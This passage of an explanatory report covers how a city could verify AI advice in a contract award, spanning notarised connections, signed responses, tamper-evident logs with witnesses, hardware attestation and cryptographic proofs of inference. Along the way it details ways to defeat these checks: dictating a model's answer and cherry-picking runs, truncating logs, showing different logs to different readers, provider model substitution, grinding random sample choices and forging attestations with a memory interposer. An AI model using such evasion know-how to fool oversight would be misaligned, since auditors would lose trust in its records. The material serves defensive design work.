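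Bidders could do some of the checking themselves. Bidder B already has its own proposal, so the officer could give it the random numbers for pieces 5 and 6 and the hashes needed to reach the root. B could then confirm, without seeing any of A's proposal, that the model received B's in full. If the record contains text that the tool extracted from B's file instead of the file itself, B would need that text too.

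### Notarising the connection when the provider does not sign

When an officer uses a website over an encrypted connection, the encryption proves what the site sent only to the officer. TLS, the protocol that encrypts the connection, begins with a handshake in which the server proves its identity with a certificate, as TLSNotary (2025) explains. The browser and the server then use shared secret keys to encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. Because the officer's computer holds the same keys as the server, it could produce a fake transcript that passes every check. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) concludes that a transcript from a session the user ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot.

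TLSNotary, an open-source project, adds a witness called a notary, which takes part while the session is running. The software works in two ways:

- In MPC mode (multi-party computation), the officer's computer connects to the website, but it shares the work of the handshake with the notary so that neither holds the complete keys. The officer therefore can't forge a message from the site.
- In proxy mode, the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy that it can't read. The officer's computer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a fact without revealing the data behind it. Here it establishes that the copied traffic belongs to a real session with that site.

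In both modes the officer can reveal some of the exchange and hide the rest, and the notary signs a statement that anyone can check later. The notary has to take part from the start, so the officer can't bring one in after getting the answer.

The reader has to trust that the notary didn't help the officer invent the session. A manager could avoid relying on someone else by running the notary's software during the session, but the mayor would then have to trust the manager. The city could also require signed statements from several independent notaries, so that the officer would have to corrupt more than one. Proxy mode adds another risk. An attacker who controls the network between the notary and the website could redirect the connection to a fake server (TLSNotary, *Introducing Proxy Mode*, 2026).

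TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times for a small exchange, with a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response, using the desktop version of the software:

| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

MPC mode is slower mainly because the user's computer must upload about 30 megabytes before the handshake begins. On a connection of 5 megabits per second, that takes about 52 seconds. The length of the answer matters much less. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) reports that the time hardly changed between responses of 1 and 51 kilobytes when the user revealed the whole response. Hiding even one byte of the largest response added about three seconds. None of these tests sent a request nearly as large as two full bids, which could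 run to several megabytes, so it is unclear how long notarising the officer's entire request would take.

The waiting time has put off at least one commercial user. According to TLSNotary, the payments service Peer replaced this kind of proof with signing hardware and cut its checks from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary has reached its first beta release but, according to its website, supports only version 1.2 of TLS. The project's roadmap, PSE's *TLSNotary*, lists work on version 1.3 as paused. If a provider switched off version 1.2, TLSNotary would not work with its site. In proxy mode, a site may also block the notary because the connection comes from a data centre instead of a home or office.

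In the city's case, the officer's connection ends at the contractor's server. Notarising it would prove what the contractor's tool displayed, but the contractor could still have rewritten the model's answer. To prove what the provider sent, the contractor would have to notarise its own connection to the provider. The method suits an officer who uses the provider's website directly, since the notarised text then comes from the company that runs the model.

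### What providers sign today

The proposal that AI companies should sign their models' text goes back at least to 2023, when the Harvard Library Innovation Lab published a post with a ChatGPT screenshot that the author had faked by editing the page in a browser. The post proposed that vendors sign each text along with the model, the prompt and the time, and record whether a safeguard had replaced the original response and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation. It suggested putting this information in a downloadable file, using the C2PA standard for provenance data, but noted that such records could reveal too much about what users had submitted.

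*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) found a signature already present in the probabilities that a model computes for its next token. Checking it requires a secret belonging to the model, so the paper describes a hypothetical law requiring providers to share that secret with a trusted third party that could settle disputes. Guan's design in March 2026 and the two Internet-Drafts in August used public keys instead, so anyone could check a signature. The open-source library *llm_sign* can already check signed responses using websites' existing certificates.

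The largest providers have not adopted any of it, as far as public evidence shows. Flores wrote in August 2026 that no provider known to him signed its responses, though EigenAI's documentation shows that at least one small service does. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced an answer. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) calls it "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

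OpenAI gives each response from its programming interface an ID, but according to the forum thread, only someone with access to the same project can use it to retrieve the response. ChatGPT's shared links come closer to what the manager needs, because OpenAI's own site displays the conversation. The person who started the thread asked for something similar for the programming interface. Another participant replied that OpenAI would need a reason to expect the feature to bring in more money.

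Some interfaces return fields whose names suggest a signature, which could easily mislead a buyer who asks a vendor whether its answers are signed.

| Provider | Field | What it contains | Can the manager use it to check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Thought signature | The model's encrypted reasoning | No |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Signature | The model's encrypted reasoning | No |
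| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning | The model's encrypted reasoning | No |

These fields let a model pick up its earlier reasoning when the user's software sends the conversation back. Google's *Thought signatures* lists two dummy values that developers can use to skip the signature check when part of a conversation came from another model. For Claude, AWS's *Thinking encryption* says the field is used to verify that Claude produced the reasoning the software sends back. Anthropic keeps the key, according to *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, so outsiders can't perform this check.

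The fields don't tie the reasoning to a particular conversation either. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reused blocks of encrypted reasoning from one OpenAI or Anthropic account in another without getting an error. An officer could send the manager a genuine block from an unrelated chat, and the manager couldn't tell.

### Leading questions with valid signatures

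The main objection to signing is that it could make advice look more reliable than it is. An officer who asks "Why is bid A better value?" will probably get a persuasive case for A. If the mayor then sees that text marked "verified", the mayor may think the model compared the bids and chose A.

A worse problem with signing only the answer is that the officer could dictate it by typing, "Reply with exactly this sentence: I recommend bid A." The model would probably comply, and the provider would sign the sentence. A signature on the answer alone is therefore very weak evidence of what a model advised. Flores's seal has this weakness because it doesn't cover the request.

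Defenders of signing reply that the receipt must also cover the prompt, as Guan's does. The officer could then no longer present the dictated sentence as the answer to a neutral question. The receipt has to cover the entire request, including earlier turns, because software that calls a model directly can usually supply those turns. An officer with some programming skill could insert a made-up reply in which the model had already favoured A, then ask it to confirm its choice.

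But binding the prompt to the answer helps only readers who can see the prompt, so the city would need a rule that the question always accompanies the answer. The mayor would then immediately spot a prompt that dictated the answer, and would notice a leading question such as "Why is bid A better value?" almost as quickly. But a question that described A's guarantee and left out B's would look fair to anyone who hadn't read both bids. The provider may also add its own instructions, and Guan's receipts don't guarantee that it hasn't.

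Nothing in the receipt can show whether the answer is right, so Flores recommends that software present a valid seal only as evidence of who signed the answer. Instead of "verified", the mayor's screen could read "The provider signed this reply to the question below", followed by the officer's question in full.

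## Keeping a complete log that cannot be quietly edited

To find out whether the officer asked 19 other times, the manager needs a log that records every exchange and that neither the officer nor the contractor can secretly rewrite.

The contractor's tool probably keeps a log already, as a database table with one row per question. Whoever administers the database can delete 19 rows with a single command and renumber the rest, so that the officer appears to have asked once. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, an Internet-Draft about recording what AI agents do, likewise objects that operators can change the logs they keep themselves and that no outside party vouches for those logs. The contractor could give the administrator's password to fewer people, but a losing bidder would still have to trust those few. With a tamper-evident log, the administrator can still change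 or delete an entry, but readers can detect it.

### From a hash chain to a signed log head

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it: cₙ = hash(cₙ₋₁, entryₙ). If the administrator deletes entry 5 of 20, the hash stored with entry 6 no longer matches. The administrator can recompute every hash from there to the end in under a second, which makes the chain consistent again. But the new last hash will differ from the original one, so anyone outside the company who saved the original hash can detect the deletion.

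Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining chain needs no repair. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, warns that a shortened file still passes its own checks, and that detecting the deletion requires a figure from outside the file. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes registering each record with an outside service, partly for this reason.

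A long chain is also slow to check. To prove that the first of a million entries leads to the latest hash, the contractor would have to send a hash for every later entry, about 32 megabytes. The hash tree that lets the officer reveal part of a receipt, also called a Merkle tree, makes this proof much shorter. Each log entry sits at the bottom of the tree, and an inclusion proof consists of the hashes a reader needs to get from one entry to the root. Because 2²⁰ is just over a million, a proof for a log of 1,000,000 entries needs at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

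The log's keeper, here the contractor, signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed log head commits the keeper to everything in the log at that moment.

The reader also needs proof that the log has only grown since the last visit. Suppose the city's auditor saved Monday's head, when the log had four entries, and receives a new one on Tuesday, when it has seven:

1. Monday's root is H₁₋₄, which covers entries 1 to 4.
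2. Tuesday's root should be the hash of H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₇ together.
3. The contractor sends H₅₋₇. The auditor combines it with the saved H₁₋₄ and compares the result with Tuesday's root.

If the contractor had removed entry 3 overnight, the first four entries would no longer produce H₁₋₄, and the contractor could not find a value for H₅₋₇ that made the roots match. This check is called a consistency proof, and it needs a few more hashes when the old log doesn't fill a whole branch of the new tree. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling give an example in which a log that grows from three entries to seven needs four hashes. They put the maximum for a log that has grown to *n* entries at log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one.

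| Entries in the log | Inclusion proof with a hash chain | Inclusion proof with a tree | Consistency proof with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Up to 32 kilobytes | Up to 320 bytes | Up to 352 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | Up to 32 megabytes | Up to 640 bytes | Up to 672 bytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | Up to 32 gigabytes | Up to 960 bytes | Up to 992 bytes |

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest contractor could keep two logs, one with all 20 runs for the auditor and one with a single run for the mayor. Both would have valid signatures, and entries would only be added, never changed or removed, so both would pass their readers' checks. Laurie and colleagues concede that their auditing methods don't prevent this, and that users therefore have to trust whoever runs the log.

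The mayor and the auditor would discover the trick if they compared log heads. Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that receives each new head with a consistency proof from the last head it signed, and signs the new head if the proof is valid. It has to store only the latest head, so witnessing takes few resources. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but catching a keeper who shows people different logs takes several.

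The number of signatures a reader should require depends on how many witnesses there are. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service for looking up people's encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of those witnesses overlap, so the keeper could get signatures on two conflicting heads only if a witness in both pairs cheated. If the service required only three signatures out of ten, the keeper could show one log to three witnesses and another to three others. Valsorda advises that the people who inspect the log should then see signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any eight must include at least one of any three.

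Witnesses also include the time in their signatures. Without a timestamp, a keeper could hide the newest entries by still handing out last week's head, a gap that Valsorda found in the first version of the keyserver. Collecting the signatures adds less than a second.

Witnesses do not read the entries, so they would sign the head of a log even if its answers were invented. The provider's receipts have to rule out invented answers. The city could use its auditor, the council clerk and a nearby university as witnesses, and require two of them to sign. There are still few public witnesses. Transparency.dev counts 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, and in April 2026 it still listed Google's production witness as in preparation.

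### Certificate Transparency and the drafts for AI agents

Tamper-evident logs already protect the web. Certificate authorities are companies that vouch for websites' public keys by issuing certificates. If one issued a certificate for the city's website to an impostor, the city might never find out. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the city can look for any it didn't request. A log that accepts a certificate immediately returns a signed timestamp. Anyone holding the timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log.

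An authority can still issue a bad certificate, but the logs work because the main browsers now refuse certificates without a log's timestamp, and because website owners have a reason to look for impostor certificates. The city could copy both conditions. The mayor would refuse any AI recommendation without an inclusion proof, and bidder B would have good reason to ask how many times the officer ran the comparison.

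The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has generalised the idea in an internet standard published in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes how to log signed statements about any product, though its examples concern software, such as lists of a program's components. The issuer signs a statement, and a logging service checks it against a published policy, records it and returns a signed proof. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer can submit some statements and withhold others, so they advise readers not to accept a statement without such a proof.

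In late November 2026, the page of the standard's working group, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, listed a common interface for logging services as being in the final editing queue. It also listed 39 related drafts. About half of those concern AI, mostly the actions of AI agents. They are individuals' proposals, which the working group has not adopted.

In Emirdag's draft, the operator signs a record of each action and an independent custodian keeps the log. Emirdag warns that the guarantees are void if one organisation does both jobs. Emirdag also accepts that an operator and custodian who conspire can rewrite the evidence undetected, and doesn't call for outside witnesses.

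The draft requires a record only for "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and decisions that affect someone's rights. The answer that led to the contract would probably qualify, but an operator could argue that the 19 discarded answers had no consequences. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) also records actions that were blocked, refused or timed out, which is closer to what the city needs. To expose selective reporting, the log must record every answer before anyone knows which one will matter.

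### The officer's 20 runs

Suppose the contractor's gateway logs each answer before displaying it. An entry contains the tender number, the user's staff number, the time and a hash of the receipt. The officer asks 20 times in one afternoon and sends the manager the better written of the two answers that favour A. The auditor, who is allowed to open the session records, finds this:

| Log entries | Time | Recommendation |
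|---|---|---|
| 48,211 to 48,218 | 14:02 to 14:19 | B, eight times |
| 48,219 | 14:21 | A |
| 48,220 to 48,226 | 14:23 to 14:36 | B, seven times |
| 48,227 | 14:38 | A (the answer sent to the manager) |
| 48,228 to 48,230 | 14:40 to 14:45 | B, three times |

The inclusion proof for entry 48,227 would not reveal any of this, because it proves that the entry is in the log, not that it is the only one about the road contract. Valsorda's keyserver has the same limitation. It can prove that a key is in the log, but not that it is the owner's latest, and anyone who wants to check has to download the whole log. That is practical for a city, since a million entries of 100 bytes come to 100 megabytes. Valsorda is working on an index that can prove it has listed every matching entry, and expected it to be ready by the end of 2026.

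Someone has to review the log. The tool should fill in the tender number itself, because if the officer could type it, 19 of the runs might end up under a different tender. The auditor should ask for an explanation before drawing conclusions, since an upload may have failed, or the officer may have restarted after noticing that bid B's price page was missing. But these reasons would not easily explain 20 identical requests with complete documents.

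### Questions that never reach the log

The officer could ask the other 19 times on a personal account, or ask a different company's model. Doğru's draft points out that a hash chain reveals whether someone removed or reordered records, but not whether someone failed to create them.

How much practising at home helps the officer depends on why the model sometimes recommends A. If it picks A in 10% of runs purely by chance, practising is useless, because the one run in the city's tool still has a 10% chance of producing A. An officer who could make 20 unlogged attempts and report any of them would have an 88% chance of getting A. But an officer who tries 20 different wordings at home may find one that nearly always produces A and then use it once at work, so the log would show a single run that looks honest. The city could remove most of the benefit of practising by fixing the wording and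 the model before the bids arrive.

If a mandatory gateway holds the city's only password for the provider's service, nobody can use the city's account without creating a log entry. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, uses a similar rule. It shows that the record of an agent's actions is complete if only the component that carries out approved actions has the credentials to act, and it includes the chance that this arrangement fails as a separate term in its error estimate. The rule suits actions better than advice, because an agent needs the bank password to make a payment, but the officer can read a recommendation on any phone without the city's password.

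Sequence numbers help detect entries that the gateway itself drops. Emirdag's draft requires each record's number to be exactly one higher than the last, and the check fails if there is a gap. If a contractor deleted run 12 after numbering it, the jump from 11 to 13 would reveal the deletion, but the check would miss an answer the contractor discarded before numbering it.

To catch that, the auditor needs a second count from somebody else. Doğru's draft compares a gateway's records with the activity counters of the database behind it. For the city, the provider's bill could serve the same purpose. If the tool sends three requests for every question (one to summarise each of two bids and one to compare them), 20 questions produce 60 billed requests. A log showing one question would account for only 3. Automatic retries might explain a few of the other 57, but not all. The auditor should get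 hourly figures directly from the provider, because a monthly total would hide a handful of missing runs among thousands.

Such comparisons can also lead to false accusations. In one case that Doğru measured, a three-second difference between clocks made a recorded access look like a bypass of the gateway. The draft therefore marks items "indeterminate" when the evidence can't settle them, and it rejects the whole period if a counter has gone backwards, since someone may have reset it. It also warns that one company often runs both the gateway and the database and can then alter both counts, so a bill from a separate provider is better evidence.

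### What providers' logs record today

The large providers offer business customers logs, but these are built for administrators who trust their own organisation. Microsoft automatically logs the use of its Copilot assistant if the customer has auditing switched on, and says these logs include users' prompts. But according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a guide for administrators, an audit entry shows only that a conversation took place and which files it involved. The wording is stored separately, and Microsoft lets customers set policies for keeping or deleting it.

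| Company | Service | What the log contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Conversations that took place and files used | 180 days by default |
| OpenAI | Compliance logs for business customers | Activity, including conversations | 30 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise audit export | Events and chat identifiers, without titles or content | The past 180 days |
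| Anthropic | Claude Platform, for software that calls the model | Logins and changes to settings, but no exchanges with the model | Starts when the customer enables it |

The last row matters most to the city because a contractor's tool would normally use that kind of service. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* confirms that the log leaves out users' interactions with the model. If the contractor built the tool on Claude, this log would not show whether the officer asked once or 20 times.

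Customers can also delete much of the underlying material. Anthropic keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, but it lets a business customer's security, legal and compliance teams retrieve or delete content. OpenAI's customers can delete items too, though OpenAI warns that they can't recover them. OpenAI keeps its own copies for no more than 30 days after the deletion request. It logs every authenticated request to its compliance service, so a deletion should leave a trace at OpenAI. None of the three companies appears to offer customers signed log heads or inclusion proofs that an outsider could check.

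The time limits are short for a contract dispute. If a bidder complained seven months after the award, a standard Copilot log would no longer be available. A Microsoft employee replying to Gudapati (2025) in *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy?* said that keeping the log longer requires the company's premium auditing product. OpenAI advises customers who want to keep logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously.

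Even an automatic log can be incomplete. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes how users could get Copilot to draw on a file without the audit entry naming it. Zack Korman reported the fault, and Microsoft fixed it. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the file's name was never logged.

The city could still use these products by downloading the logs and conversations every night, hashing the files, adding the hashes to its own tamper-evident log and sending the new head to its witnesses. A staff member could delete a conversation before the nightly download, but could not change one afterwards without leaving evidence.

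### Committing to an answer before acting on it

An official who creates the record after the award can tailor it to fit. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that organisations log an AI's answer before they act on it, along with a proof that the answer follows the rules. They call this proof-carrying output. It works in five steps:

1. An authority publishes a rule in a form that software can check.
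2. The AI system returns its answer with a formal proof that the answer complies with the rule.
3. The organisation has independent software check the proof.
4. Before acting, it commits the question, rule, answer, proof, time and version of the checking software to an append-only ledger.
5. It then acts on the answer, and reveals the proof only if an auditor asks.

The commitment hides its contents but prevents the organisation from replacing them later. Avni and colleagues built working examples for calculating tax, checking a self-driving vehicle's compliance and making recommendations transparent.

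A purchasing rule could be simple enough for this. Software can check two lists of figures against the rule "The winner must meet every mandatory requirement, and no other qualifying bid may be cheaper", but it cannot check for "better value" in the same way. Avni and colleagues also exclude free-form prose, such as the officer's two-page answer, and leave open whether the inputs are genuine and whether the rule is a good one. The proof could therefore be valid even if the award was wrong because someone had entered bid B's price incorrectly.

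The city could adopt the fourth step without the proofs by refusing to award a contract until the recommendation is in the log. That would stop anyone from producing a convenient AI answer after bidder B complained. It would not expose selective reporting by itself, because the officer could run the model 20 times and log only the answer the city acted on.

### Confidentiality and storage

A complete log of the city's questions would be valuable to a competitor, so the log should hold only hashes and the city should keep the session records elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or sensitive to send to a logging service. Each hash needs a random number, as in a receipt. Witnesses need only the log heads and consistency proofs, so they learn nothing about the bids.

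Staff and tender numbers are harder to hide, because the auditor has to search for them and a competitor could guess them. Valsorda had the same problem with email addresses. The keyserver replaces each address with the output of a verifiable random function, a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check with the public key. The city could give only the auditor the values for the road contract.

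Times and totals can leak information too. Emirdag's draft notes that even without seeing the contents, an observer can see how often an agent is active and when. A bidder who saw a burst of entries the night before an award might guess that the decision was close. The city could limit access to the entries while publishing the heads.

Logs that nobody can shorten also conflict with requests to delete personal data. Emirdag's draft leaves whoever runs the log to resolve this conflict. If the log stores hashes, the city could delete a session record and its random number, leaving only a meaningless string, but this would also destroy the evidence. Valsorda warns that losing an original looks the same as refusing to hand it over, so the city should log each deletion with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

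Storage is a smaller problem. The tree for a million entries takes about 64 megabytes. A million session records with 5 megabytes of documents each would take 5 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The city needs only one copy of a file that appears in many sessions, so the officer's 20 runs would add 20 short answers and no extra copies of the bids.

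## Confirming that the named model produced the answer

A provider could have signed the sample receipt for the road contract, naming model-x-2026-10-14 as the model, even if it had secretly used a cheaper one.

Model substitution takes several forms. A provider might send the question to a smaller model when its servers are busy. It might also quantise the model, storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely to save memory and computing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also lists skipped layers, a truncated context and a smaller reasoning budget.

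The best evidence that services don't always run the model they name comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for comparison. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Answers from 11 of them were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta released. Some of those providers may have misconfigured their software rather than cheated, but their customers were still not getting the model as released.

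### From the chip's key to the answer

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a program from everything else on the machine, including the owner's software. According to Cohere, an AI company that serves its models this way, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads at the start and signs it with keys that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement, known as a quote, is a hardware attestation. Cohere's version covers both the main processor and the GPU, which does most of a model's arithmetic.

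A quote describes software, not any particular answer, so something has to connect the two. Phala, which sells access to models running in protected hardware, documents each link. Requests go to a gateway on an Intel processor, which forwards them to a host that runs the model. If the contractor's tool used this service, its software would make these checks:

1. It sends the gateway a fresh random number and receives a quote.
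2. It checks the quote against certificates and security data from Intel, which shows that a genuine Intel chip signed it and whether that chip's security updates are current.
3. It confirms that the quote covers both the random number and a hash of the gateway's public keys. The quote is therefore new, and the keys belong to the software that the chip measured.
4. It replays the log of what the machine loaded, obtains a hash of the gateway's configuration and looks for that hash on a list of reviewed releases. The list has to come from somewhere other than the gateway.
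5. It opens an encrypted connection to one of the attested keys and sends the question and the bids.
6. It fetches the receipt, checks the signature against another attested key, and compares the hashes in the receipt with the exact request and answer.
7. It follows a reference in the receipt to the evidence about the host that ran the model.

If every check succeeds, Intel has certified the chip, the chip has attested to the gateway's software and keys, and one of those keys has signed the answer. Ordinary programs that call the service run none of these checks. The contractor would also have to save the evidence promptly, because Phala warns that its receipts are not a permanent public log.

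The first six checks concern the gateway, which doesn't run the model. For the host, Phala's *TCB and Claims* labels each claim "asserted", "refuted" or "unknown", and tells customers to treat "unknown" as not proven. Phala describes the claim about the weights, which matters most to the mayor, as "not generally proven". A valid GPU attestation doesn't prove it, since a genuine chip in protected mode can run any model.

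A host could close this gap if its measured software hashed the weights while loading them and put the hash in the receipt. The model's developer would also have to publish the correct hash. Since a hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, this could work for closed models, whose weights are secret. A draft format for an Attested Inference Receipt, circulating at the IETF (2026), links the model's identity to hashes of the input and output. The draft describes the receipt as evidence rather than a verdict, because someone still has to check the platform's attestation.

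Even a correct measurement can describe insecure software. *Is private inference real yet?*, a review of attested services, found in May 2026 that Phala's own models on a service called RedPill started from a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in with full control of the machine. The quote would still have been valid, because the chip had accurately measured the insecure system. Phala's instructions now say that its software kit doesn't distinguish development from production systems, and recommend a separate tool that does.

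In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that they placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can produce a valid attestation for software that never ran. A later forum review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. The same keys undermine the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*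 (2025) says the company plans no fix.

Physical attacks are a more serious problem when hardware is used to detect model substitution than when it is used to protect data from outsiders, because the provider who would profit from substitution may own the servers. An attestation quote from a machine in another company's data centre is stronger evidence, since the provider would need an accomplice there to tamper with the machine.

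The method adds little computation, because the chip signs a statement about the software instead of proving that the arithmetic is correct. But the provider needs suitable chips, and Song notes that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### Proving the arithmetic

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights once, which fixes them as a hash would. It then sends a proof with an answer, showing that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x the prompt, r the random seed for choosing tokens, F the model's rules of calculation and y the answer. A provider that had used other weights could not feasibly construct a valid proof. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights, so a company can use one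 to prove which closed model it ran.

Checking such a proof can take much less computation than the original calculation. Models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a random test exposes a wrong product. Suppose the provider says that W × X = Y, where W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), X has (5, 6) and (7, 8), and Y has (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3.
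2. Multiplying Y by them gives 19×2 + 22×3 = 104 and 43×2 + 50×3 = 236.
3. Multiplying X by them gives 28 and 38, and multiplying W by those gives 104 and 236. The results match.
4. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, step 2 would have given 239 instead of 236.

The test saves no multiplications on tables this small, but for tables with 4,096 rows and columns it takes about 50 million, compared with about 69 billion for the full product. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses the test as a quick diagnostic. The checker must have W to run the test, so full proof systems use more complex methods in which the provider answers random challenges about the committed weights.

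Proofs have become much faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed the DeepProve system on versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Solberg's system and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026, handle models many times larger.

| Model | Parameters (number of weights) | Tokens covered | Proving time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 16 | 104 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
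| GPT-2 Medium | 0.35 billion | 16 | 222 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 16 | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 4,096 | 85 seconds | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 93 seconds | Solberg |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 seconds | Solberg |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | 1,024 | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Solberg, on FlashProve |

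The GPT-2 tests ran on ordinary processors and the other tests ran on a single GPU, so hardware accounts for part of the improvement. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

Proving an answer still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Song puts FlashProve's time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a server with eight GPUs needs to read the same text. A company serving millions of people would not want to prove every answer. But Solberg's proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6 cents, which is trivial next to the value of a road contract. A provider could store exchanges and prove only the few that somebody questions.

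Long documents are a harder problem for the city. Two 40-page bids might come to 50,000 tokens, about three times the length of Solberg's longest test, and FlashProve's tests used windows of only 1,024 tokens. The work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the length, and it already made up about half of the total work in Solberg's longest proofs.

The systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely to follow the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, according to Solberg, and it accepts a truncated reply as complete. If the answer ended with "choose B if the work can wait until May", a provider could drop that clause and still prove the rest. Solberg's proof covers every token, the random seed and the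 point where the answer stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights.

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds at each step. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Lim and Yong found 84.8% to 84.9% agreement for their conversion of a smaller model. Those differences need not make answers worse. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The original and converted models could still disagree when two bids are close. The proof would apply to the officer's answer only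 if the provider served the converted model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that proofs could reveal when a routing service swaps models to save money or an attacker tampers with the tokens. However, Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not a marketing name, so a reseller could commit to a cheap model and advertise it as an expensive one unless the developer publishes the genuine commitment for customers to check against.

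### Proving only a sample

A provider can save time by proving only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong divide Llama-2-70B's work into 163 chunks. The provider commits to all the values passed between chunks, then proves the first chunk, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a machine without a GPU, and checking took 46 seconds.

If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is wrong, three random picks have a 1.9% chance of finding it. Reaching a 50% chance would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and reaching 95% would take 160. Replacing the whole model would make nearly every chunk wrong, so three picks would almost certainly expose it. Sampling therefore works much better against a provider that replaces the model to save money than against one that alters a single step to favour bid A.

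The provider must not control the random choice. If a formula derives the choice from the provider's commitments alone, the provider can fabricate some values, see which chunks the formula selects, and try different values until no fabricated chunk is selected. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. An outside party should record the commitments first and then supply the random number.

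Song's system checks samples of a closed model's calculation as it normally runs, in floating point, and hides the weights and the system prompt. In one test, it took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At the default setting, a provider could get up to just under half of the calculation wrong, measured by the amount of computation, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation. Song chose the default to catch wholesale cheating, since sending even one question to a cheaper model makes every part of that calculation wrong.

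### Rounding and the verifier's tolerance

Anyone who holds the model's weights could skip the proof and run the model again. But rounding can make two honest runs differ even with the temperature at zero. A computer that kept only three significant figures would add 1,000, 4 and 4 in two ways:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears when the computer rounds.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

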